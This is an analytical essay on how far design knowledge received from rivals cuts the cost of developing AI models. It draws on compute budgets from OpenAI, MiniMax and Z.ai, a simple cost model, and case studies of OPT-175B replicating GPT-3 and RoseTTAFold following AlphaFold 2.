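# How much design knowledge from others lowers the cost of AI research and development

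## What is design knowledge, and in what forms does it pass between AI developers?

Design knowledge is anything learned in building a system that helps someone else build one, including ideas, specifications, code, records of what failed, and the know-how of the people who did the work. It is valuable in AI because advanced systems cost a great deal to develop, while many of the improvements behind them are easy to copy once found. A company may experiment for months to find a better way to train a model, then publish it or lose it to a rival that hires its staff or breaks into its computers. Below, "leader" means the developer that first obtained the knowledge, and "recipient" means the one that receives, copies or steals it. How much the recipient saves affects what companies choose to publish and how long a technical lead is likely to last.

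### How developers make a large model

Most of the systems in question are large language models, which produce text and code and increasingly operate other software. Each is a neural network, meaning layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A training procedure sets the weights automatically by running examples through the network, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. People in the field use "compute" to mean both the calculation this takes and the chips that do it.

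The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, removing duplicates and harmful material. They then choose an architecture, the arrangement of the network's layers. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the model pick out the parts of the input that matter most. Pre-training runs enormous amounts of data through the network over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones.

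Developers do many small training runs before the expensive one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail, because the team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, released its code, data and training logs along with its models. The team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to one of 32 billion. Small models score no better than chance on many mathematics and programming tests, so the team had to build a separate set of measurements that could detect differences between them. Those measurements are also design knowledge, although users of the finished model never see them.

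The final training run is the computation that produces the released model. Exploration spending covers the rest of the research compute, which goes to experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models that are never released.

An improvement in method usually acts as a compute multiplier, reducing the computation needed for a given performance by some factor. It can also be described as an increase in the developer's "effective compute", which is the compute it actually uses times the multiplier. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and costs $10 million to train. A multiplier of 2 would cut that cost to $5 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often around 1.2, sometimes around 2 and occasionally around 10. A modern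 model contains many such improvements. Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 36 in the pre-training of two models, Meta's LLaMA 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3.

The multiplier is useful, but its value depends on how performance is measured. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with most of Olmo 3's settings but a different architecture. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% less training data and computation, a multiplier of about 2. Measured by how well the two models predicted ordinary web text, the reduction was 35%, a multiplier of about 1.5.

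The value of an insight can also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared the transformer with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that scale, according to Epoch AI's account of their data in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Both scales are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to frontier models. Still, the same insight may be worth much less to a recipient with few chips than to the leader that found it. By contrast, layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, gives gains at all model sizes, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

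### Algorithmic insights

The most careful recent definition comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July by RAND, an American research organisation. It defines algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. It groups them by whether they apply before and during pre-training (architectures, data cleaning, ways of keeping training stable), after it (such as learning from human preferences), or when the finished model is in use. The definition covers both the concept and its practical implementation. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is public, unless someone has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

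Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties that distinguish one insight from another. They wrote with security in mind, but most of the properties matter just as much for what a recipient saves. Size ranges from a few spoken sentences to training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of people inside the company who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight exists, whether in documents, source code, weights or somebody's head, and one training recipe is often in several of these at once. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. Anyone who uses a reasoning model can tell that such models exist and work, but a subtle training trick may not be detectable.

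The other two properties, transferability and shelf life, determine an insight's value. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that some innovations suit only one firm's combination of models, chips and surrounding software, and so may never spread through the industry. Shelf life depends on how soon something better replaces the insight and how soon someone else finds it independently. Independent discovery also limits the time saved, because a recipient that would have made the discovery itself in three weeks gains at most three weeks.

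Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how hard it is to take. Their example of an insight that is both transformative and compact is the transformer's attention mechanism. They also contrast insights with weights. Someone who obtains a weight file can run the model immediately, while someone who obtains a training method can use it on every later model if they have the chips, data and engineers.

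This last condition is called absorptive capacity. It consists of the skills, equipment and prior research that let a recipient use outside knowledge. Absorption cost is what the recipient spends on understanding, adapting, testing and debugging what it receives, and it should fall as absorptive capacity rises. Part of the cost arises because some of the leader's knowledge is tacit, which means people use it but have not written it down, or cannot fully do so. An example would be an engineer's sense of when a training run is about to go wrong. Codification turns such know-how into text, code or drawings that a stranger can use.

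### From a bare demonstration to a hired expert

Design knowledge can reach a recipient in at least seven forms, listed here roughly from least to most informative. Model outputs and weights fall outside RAND's definition of an insight, but the list includes them because a recipient can learn from them or build on them.

| Form | What the recipient gets | What it must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that something works | Confidence that the search has an answer | Find the method |
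| A general idea | A direction, and grounds for dropping others | Work out the algorithm, data and settings |
| A paper or specification | The method in outline, with results to check against | Write the code, fill the gaps, tune it |
| Code and settings | A procedure that runs | Supply chips and often data; adapt it to its own model |
| Model outputs | Examples to imitate | Train a capable model of its own on them |
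| Weights | A finished model | Find hardware to run it; learn separately how to build the next one |
| People | Judgement, including memory of what failed | Supply chips, data and colleagues; rebuild what one person cannot carry |

Knowledge of how to build reasoning models has spread publicly in most of these forms. These models learn to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. Rivals could now be confident that work in this direction would succeed, even before anyone explained how the model worked.

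OpenAI's announcement also revealed the general idea by reporting that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. From there, *o1 a technical primer* infers that the model has no separate search program and learns to search within its own chain of thought. If so, a rival could skip building a search program. But OpenAI did not disclose the details, and the primer concedes that nobody outside the company knew exactly how o1 worked.

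In January 2025, DeepSeek published a written specification in its technical report on R1, a reasoning model roughly on a par with o1. The report described the training algorithm, which omits the second network that many reinforcement learning methods use to judge work in progress. But according to *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the R1 report, like OpenAI's announcement, concealed key technical details, and others were struggling to reproduce the results. According to *VAPO* (2025), one omission was a problem called entropy collapse, in which the model's answers become so similar during training that the reward can barely distinguish between them. A reader of the R1 report would have had to discover, diagnose and fix this problem independently.

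The DAPO team published its fixes together with its code and dataset, so a recipient no longer had to write and debug the system itself, but still needed chips and a pre-trained model. The recipient may also have to find new settings. Ettinger and colleagues report that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is so limited that they had to run several experiments to find good settings for each new base model. For one early post-training step, they tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in parallel, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours.

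Developers can avoid some of this work by using another model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". How much the student can learn from those answers depends on what the teacher's owner chooses to show. As Amodei points out, o1 displayed only its final answer, whereas R1 displayed its chain of thought, which gives a student every step to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. It adds that distillation cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher.

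R1's weights were also public, so anybody with enough hardware could run the model or train it further. But the weights didn't give other developers a working process for making such a model, and groups at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Berkeley and elsewhere tried to reproduce R1's abilities themselves. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) lists several of these projects, including one that aimed to rebuild all three stages of R1's training. This is why "open-weight" models are distinguished from "fully open" ones such as Olmo 3, which was released with its data, code and intermediate versions. OpenAI released the code and weights of GPT-1, its first language model, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that from GPT-3 onwards it kept weights closed and training procedures secret.

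The order of the table is therefore only rough. Weights are more useful than anything above them to a recipient that wants a working model next week, but good code with an explanation may well be more useful than weights to one that wants to build the next generation of models.

People come last because they can bring some of every other form of design knowledge, plus tacit knowledge. A researcher who had worked on o1 could tell a new employer which reward schemes had failed and in what order to try the rest, which papers seldom record. But one person can remember a trick and hardly a whole pipeline, and a specialist in reinforcement learning is of little use to a company without a decent base model. Amodei thought in early 2025 that several companies could produce reasoning models if they started from a strong pre-trained model, and that R1 was probably very cheap to make for a company that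 already had DeepSeek-V3. There is separate evidence on how much AI know-how is hard to write down.

### Money, compute and time

People often say that a recipient of design knowledge "saves" without specifying whether they mean time, computing or money, and a large saving in one may not be a large saving in another. Ettinger and colleagues give all three for their 32-billion-weight reasoning model. They used a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and about 56 days passed between the start of training and the model's evaluation. That is roughly 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

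If the team had received an insight with a multiplier of 2 that applied to every stage, it could have cut its costs by about half, either by finishing in about 28 days on the same cluster or by using half the chips for 56 days. Or it could have spent the full time and money on a better model. *Compute Multipliers* (2023) describes the same choice for a company with 4,000 chips at $25,000 each, where a 5% gain is worth $5 million of hardware. According to Amodei, companies in practice put the whole gain into smarter models and tend to spend more on training. A recipient's budget may therefore show no saving, even when the knowledge was very valuable.

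Time can also change independently of the other two. The 56 days cover applying a known recipe, not doing substantial new research. A developer that learns from a rival that an approach doesn't work may save months of experiments, but its final run will cost the same. An expensive hire might save compute and time while raising the wage bill.

A percentage saving also depends on the total it is measured against. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, while Amodei estimates that the 50,000 chips the company reportedly had were worth on the order of $1 billion. An insight that halved the cost of the training run would have saved $3 million, which is 50% of the training cost but about 0.3% of the value of the chips.

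## Which development costs can a recipient avoid?

A recipient of design knowledge can skip some of the search for a good recipe, but it still has to train the model. The most it can save therefore depends on how a developer's costs divide between searching and training. Companies rarely disclose this split. The best estimates come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI that covers OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

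| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share on final training runs | Exploration spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

All three companies spent more than three-quarters of their budgets on exploration, even though OpenAI's budget was over 20 times the size of either of the others.

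### How firm the estimates are

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings gave their spending on research compute. The filings did not give the cost of each training run. But both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how many arithmetic operations each model took and convert the operations to dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

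Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, with a price of $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. They ran 50,000 simulations with values drawn from around these ranges. Pre-training at 15% utilisation and $3.00 costs almost five times as much as the same work at 35% and $1.50, so the error bars on a model's estimated cost are wide even when the number of operations is known. Denain and Wu also assumed that companies release a model about one quarter after paying for the compute.

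MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. Much of it comes from one video-generating model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, or 4% to 36% of MiniMax's total spending on research compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is somewhat too low because it removes Hailuo's training from the final runs but leaves Hailuo's research in the total.

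The totals may also be slightly wrong. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with $141 million for the twelve months ending on the same date. If the true twelve-month total is higher, the share spent on final runs is lower than 22.6%. For Z.ai, the two sets of figures imply spending of about $33 million in the second half of 2024 and $183 million in the first half of 2025. With growth that fast, an error of one quarter in matching spending to models could change the share considerably.

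OpenAI had published no accounts, so Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. The final runs would account for about 12% of the total with no spreading and about 8% with three years, so the assumption doesn't matter very much.

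The cost of GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive model OpenAI released in the period, matters more. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Combining all the low estimates, including the price of a chip-hour, gives $130 million, and combining the high ones gives $1.2 billion. That is between 3% and 24% of OpenAI's spending on research compute. So the 9.6% could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but exploration would still account for most of the spending.

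All these shares measure money, and the shares of arithmetic operations are probably different. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug. If final runs reached 30% utilisation and experiments 15%, OpenAI's final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 18% of the operations. Money is the right measure for a question about cost, since an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one.

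Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and that it split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users. That implies research compute of around $8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI still uses its estimate for 2024 when describing how much research compute went to final runs.

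Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. These totals cover all purposes, so they don't show how much Anthropic spent on exploration.

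### A simple cost model

Call the cost of the final runs T and the cost of exploration E. The leader pays T + E. Suppose the knowledge lets a recipient avoid a share s of the exploration, at an absorption cost of A. The recipient then pays

T + (1 − s)E + A

and saves sE − A compared with the leader. If A is larger than sE, the recipient would have done better to ignore the knowledge and repeat the research.

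OpenAI's figures for 2024 give T = $0.5 billion and E = $4.5 billion. The values of s and A below are only illustrations, because no good measurements of either exist for a whole company.

| Share of exploration avoided (s) | Absorption cost (A) | Recipient pays | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0.5 billion | 90%, or tenfold |
| 0.8 | $0.45 billion | $1.85 billion | 63% |
| 0.5 | $0.45 billion | $3.2 billion | 36% |
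| 0.1 | $0.45 billion | $5 billion | none |

Very large savings are easily lost. The recipient's total cost is more than three times as high in the second row as in the first, even though the recipient still avoids 80% of the exploration. Even a fivefold saving requires absorption and the remaining exploration to cost no more than $0.5 billion combined, or 11% of what the leader spent on exploration.

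In the model, the recipient also has to pay for the final runs however good the knowledge is, which limits the savings. A developer with MiniMax's split between final runs and other development costs could cut its total costs by a factor of at most about 4.4. With Z.ai's split, the limit is about 8.

The 36% saving in the table compares the recipient's costs with the leader's, but one could also compare them with what the recipient would pay working alone. Alone, it might settle for a worse recipe and need a bigger final run. If that recipe were half as efficient, final runs would cost $1 billion for the same performance, and the total with the same exploration would be $5.5 billion. Paying $3.2 billion instead saves 42%. The two savings differ little because final runs are a small part of the total cost. The difference would be much larger for a developer that did little exploration.

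### Can followers really skip exploration?

Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending goes to exploration, a competitor that learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. In the tenfold case, the competitor would skip all of the exploration. There are a few reasons to expect a smaller saving.

Exploration produces synthetic data as well as knowledge, and a recipient must generate that data again unless it comes with the recipe. If OpenAI had spent $1 billion of its $4.5 billion on generating synthetic data, then s could not exceed 0.78, and the largest possible saving would drop from tenfold to a little over threefold.

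Another problem is that part of a year's exploration is for models that come out later. A recipient copying this year's model can skip that work, but the leader could have skipped it too if it had decided to stop at this year's model. Counting it as a benefit of the transferred knowledge therefore overstates the benefit. The $4.5 billion also excludes exploration from earlier years that this year's models draw on, which understates the benefit. At a company whose budget grows quickly, the overstatement is probably larger.

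Companies behind the frontier provide a more direct test. Denain and Wu reasoned that such companies should need fewer experiments and so should put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, perhaps partly because it allegedly distilled Anthropic's models, but Z.ai's share, 12.3%, is similar to OpenAI's.

The cost model can turn these shares into rough values of s. If each follower, working alone, would have needed as much exploration per dollar of final training as OpenAI did, then MiniMax avoided about 64% of its exploration, after absorption costs, and Z.ai about 24%. These estimates are unreliable. Applying the same calculation to the 90% interval for MiniMax without Hailuo gives savings from zero to about 65%.

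Followers also choose how to spend what they save. Amodei observes that companies put efficiency gains into better models, so a follower that saves $50 million on questions others have already answered may well spend it exploring new ones. Z.ai's split is therefore decent evidence that followers do more than copy, but weak evidence of how much they could skip if they only wanted to copy.

### The value of knowing what failed

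Much of exploration goes into ideas that don't work, and a recipient can save a lot by hearing about them. Suppose a problem has ten possible fixes, each equally likely to be the only one that works, and each costs $10 million to test. A developer that tries them one at a time needs 5.5 tests on average, which cost $55 million. If it knows which fix works, it needs only one confirming test, which costs $10 million. If it knows only that five particular fixes fail, it has five left to try and needs three tests on average, which cost $30 million.

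So knowing half of the failures gives more than half of the saving that knowing the answer would, and knowing all nine is as good as knowing the answer. Whether the developer saves time as well as money depends on how it searches. A company in a hurry might run all ten tests at once for $100 million. Knowing five failures would then save it $50 million but no time.

In practice, knowing what failed could be worth more than this, because the recipient often already knows what worked. Successful methods appear in papers and are sometimes visible in the product, while failed ones mostly stay inside the company. A recipient who has read the paper still doesn't know which obvious improvements the leader tried and abandoned.

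A report of failure is less reliable than a report of success. A method can fail because of a bug, a bad setting or a model that was too small, so a recipient that rules it out may miss something valuable. A useful record of failures has to include how the leader ran the test and why it thinks the method failed.

### What the successful experiments cost

Barnett provides a way to check how much of exploration consists of the experiments behind successful ideas. For each of the 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

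Experiment costs vary widely. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. Repeating them would cost about $90 on the kind of chip Denain and Wu assume, at 25% utilisation and $2 per hour. The most expensive entry is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming pieces of text at once instead of one. It took about 3.85 × 10²³ operations, which would cost nearly $900,000 on the same assumptions.

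Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. They may still need a lot of hardware. One method of splitting a model across many chips took almost no computation to test but used a cluster as fast as nearly 500 H100s.

Barnett's entries total about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost around $3.3 million today, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's exploration spending in 2024. The comparison is unfair in several ways, most of which Barnett lists. Papers seldom report failed experiments. Checking later whether an innovation holds up at larger scale can take far more compute than the original paper did. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and anything that companies keep secret.

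Repeating the successful experiments takes very little compute compared with exploration as a whole. If the rest of that compute goes mostly to failed ideas, a recipient that knows which ideas succeeded could avoid nearly all of it. If it goes mostly to large-scale checks and synthetic data, the recipient would have to repeat much of that work. Barnett's data don't show which is the case. He suggests interviewing researchers about how much compute they use beyond what they publish, which would help.

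The catalogue also suggests that the compute used to develop an idea is a poor guide to its value to a recipient. Knowing about the transformer in advance would save about $90 if the only alternative were to repeat that paper's experiments. The recipient mainly avoids the years researchers might have spent trying other designs, and the larger final runs those designs would have needed.

New ideas are getting more expensive to test. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the number of operations required grew by a factor of 2.5 per year, while the computation available per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3. The dollar cost therefore roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ operations, or about $2 million at the prices above. The experiments that a recipient can avoid are therefore likely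 to become a larger expense. However, about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

Confusing T with T + E can make comparisons very misleading. The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3, which many people took as proof that a company could develop a leading model for $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report from December 2024 calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report explicitly stated that the figure covered only the official training of the model and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes wages, and because it is based on a rental price, it is not what DeepSeek paid to buy its chips.

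Barnett's catalogue allows a lower estimate of part of the missing cost. DeepSeek developed five of the innovations he lists for V3, including a method of compressing the memory that attention needs. The published experiments behind those five took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, which would cost around $1.2 million on the assumptions above. That adds about a fifth to the $5.6 million, before counting any failed experiments.

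The total was probably much higher. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in Epoch AI's analysis, the research compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is a guess, since DeepSeek has different hardware and may do more or less exploratory research than the others.

A recipient of V3's design would still have to spend roughly $5.6 million, and any savings would come from the development costs that this figure excludes.

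### Staff

Compute is the largest research cost, but developers also pay the people who plan and interpret experiments. Epoch AI broke down the total expenses of three companies in 2025.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
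| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included in staff | 27% | 15% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their filings. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because Epoch AI derived them from press reports of the company's optimistic projections near the end of the year.

MiniMax spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much. The staff costs seem to cover all employees, so the ratio would be higher if only researchers were counted.

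Staff costs probably fall less than compute costs when a developer receives design knowledge. The recipient needs fewer experiments, which saves compute, but much of the cost of absorbing the knowledge is engineers' time.

This makes the overall saving smaller than the saving on compute. If final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's research compute in the first half of 2025 too, halving its exploration while keeping all its staff would have saved about $80 million. That is 44% of its spending on research compute, 31% of its spending on research compute and staff together, and 26% of its total expenses.

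## How cheaply have rivals reproduced published or announced AI results?

Budget shares give an upper limit on what a recipient could save. Cases where developers reproduced a rival's work better indicate what recipients save in practice, although the headline figures can be misleading. In the cases below, the recipient worked from a paper, a conference talk, a product it could try or, in one case, only a rumour.

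### GPT-3 and OPT-175B

In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper describing the architecture and main training settings of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI later sold access to the model over the internet but kept the weights, dataset and training software to itself. Two years after the paper, Meta released a deliberate replica called OPT-175B. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies that Ben Cottier finished for Rethink Priorities in late 2022, estimates what each model took to build.

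| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (90% range $5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

OPT-175B's compute cost about an eighth as much as GPT-3's in total, but this ratio is not evidence that Meta saved anything by learning from OpenAI. Cottier had no records of what either company spent on experiments, so he assumed that each total was about three times the cost of the final run, with a 90% range of two to five times, based on his own intuition and one expert's opinion. Treating the ranges as lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), multiplying them and taking the average gives totals of about $50 million and $6 million,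 which match the table. GPT-3's total is 4.1 times the cost of its final run, compared with 3.5 times for OPT-175B, only because the cost of GPT-3's final run is more uncertain and a wider lognormal distribution has a higher average, so the difference doesn't mean that OpenAI explored more.

The sevenfold drop in the cost of the final run is better grounded, but most of it comes from better hardware. Meta copied GPT-3's size and the amount of text it processed, so both runs needed about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips. Meta used the newer A100, which is 2.5 times as fast at its peak and has 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Cottier puts the A100's overall advantage at up to six times, for a similar rental price. That leaves a factor of 1.2 to 2.8 for better software, cheaper chip-hours and everything else. If GPT-3's final run cost only $5 million, the low end of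 his range, the hardware may account for the whole drop.

Energy use also suggests that hardware mattered a lot. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes another open model of about this size, lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3 and 324 for OPT-175B, about a quarter as much. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report that their model had a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint, but that figure also reflects cleaner electricity.

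Some of the better software was itself design knowledge, but it came from Nvidia, not OpenAI. OpenAI had not explained how it spread GPT-3's training over many chips. Nvidia's researchers worked out their own methods and released them in 2021 with a free code library, Megatron-LM, which Meta used. A company copying another's model can therefore draw on several leaders at once, and the one it copies may not save it the most work.

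### What Meta saved through knowledge

To estimate the saving from knowledge alone, one can compare how much each company spent on exploration relative to its final run. According to *BLOOM*, OPT's developers put their total carbon footprint at roughly twice that of the final run once they counted experiments. If money followed the same pattern, Meta's total was twice its final-run cost. At equal chip prices, and with final runs of the same size, the saving is

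1 − (Meta's ratio of total to final-run cost ÷ OpenAI's ratio)

If OpenAI also spent only twice the cost of its final run, Meta saved nothing. If OpenAI spent three times that cost, Meta saved 33%. At five times, Meta saved 60%, and at ten times, 80%. An industry researcher told Cottier that OpenAI's total was almost certainly at least double the cost of the final run, and that a tenfold ratio would not be shocking for a team learning to build such a model from scratch.

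Even then, OpenAI's paper would not deserve all the credit, because Meta had already trained a conventional model with 13 billion weights and a larger one that used only some of its weights at a time. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 and got as far as a model with 20 billion weights in early 2022. It spent only a third of its compute on preliminary work. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the team had already trained several smaller models, had talked at length with researchers at the leading companies and had "probably got a bit lucky". Experience or luck, as well as a good description of the target, can reduce the amount of preliminary work needed.

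OPT-175B also took less staff time than GPT-3. Multiplying the size of each core team by the length of its project gives 2,300 person-days for GPT-3 and about 860 for OPT-175B, a drop of 63%. The measure is rough because Cottier counted team members from the contributions listed in each paper. Free software accounts for some of the difference.

The GPT-3 paper did little to help Meta keep its training run going. At the speed that Zhang and colleagues report, training would have taken about 25 days on their 992 chips without interruptions. Over two months, hardware failures led the team to replace more than 100 machines and restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Sometimes the model's prediction error jumped, and the team had to return to an earlier saved version and lower the learning rate. The team also tried a different training algorithm, which soon stopped making progress, and switched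 to a newer version of Megatron-LM partway through. The finished model, OPT-175B, roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard tasks and did worse on 3, while small test sets made several of the others hard to judge. When the questions included worked examples, OPT-175B did slightly worse than GPT-3 on average.

The knowledge that would have made the final run much cheaper arrived after Meta had finished training. In March 2022, DeepMind published a formula for a language model's loss, meaning its average prediction error:

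loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model is trained on. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the term for model size contributes 0.06 to the loss and the term for data contributes 0.25. The model was far too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion weights could reach the same loss on 1.2 trillion tokens. It would need 1.05 × 10²³ operations, about a third as many as GPT-3. The formula was therefore a compute multiplier of about 3 for anyone who wanted to match GPT-3, although equal loss doesn't guarantee equal scores on every task. Meta's team had copied this inefficiency along with OpenAI's settings.

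### Why the replica took two years

Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3 was published, but it needed only 78 days to get a trained model and roughly another four months to publish it. For most of the 23 months, apparently nobody with enough chips was trying to build a replica and give it away, so the delay is a poor measure of how hard the work was.

DeepMind was much faster. It finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. According to Cottier, DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, and lacked only the insight that such a large model would be so useful. For other developers, the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models this large.

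Experience could partly replace compute. Cottier estimates that a team with a total compute budget of about $2 million could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 only with the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI companies. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could afford failed runs and inefficient code. The same paper could therefore be worth several million dollars more to an experienced team than to an inexperienced one. These figures come from a simple model that Cottier calls flawed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing frontier systems in the hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which rules out full replication by independent researchers.

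### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from the order of its amino acids. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a blind test of prediction methods, by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined its approach at the CASP14 conference but did not publish the method or release the code for another seven months.

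The outline contained five ideas, which Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list in their introduction:

- give the network the full set of related protein sequences rather than statistics computed from them;
- use attention, so that the network can connect distant parts of the chain;
- pass information back and forth between one track for the sequence and another for distances between amino acids;
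- adjust the positions of the atoms directly, with a network that handles rotated structures consistently;
- train everything together, from the input sequence to the final coordinates.

David Baker's team at the University of Washington did not know DeepMind's exact architecture, the measures of error used in training or the training tricks. The team tried many ways of connecting the parts of the network and first built a two-track system that easily beat its own earlier method. Adding a third track for coordinates improved the results further, so the final system, RoseTTAFold, was not a straight copy. An independent testing service was already evaluating it in mid-May 2021, about five and a half months after the conference. The team's paper and DeepMind's came out on the same day in July.

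RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reads average scores of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2 off a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper, on a scale that measures how well the predicted shape fits the real one. Missing knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Baek and colleagues point out that limited chip memory restricted the size of their models, and that DeepMind reported using several chips for days on a single prediction. RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one gaming chip, after searching for related proteins for about an hour and a half.

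RoseTTAFold's final training run used 64 V100 chips for four weeks, or about 43,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $86,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This estimate excludes the many designs the team tried first. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021), one postdoctoral researcher, Minkyung Baek, led the work, but the paper has 32 authors, some of whom contributed laboratory data.

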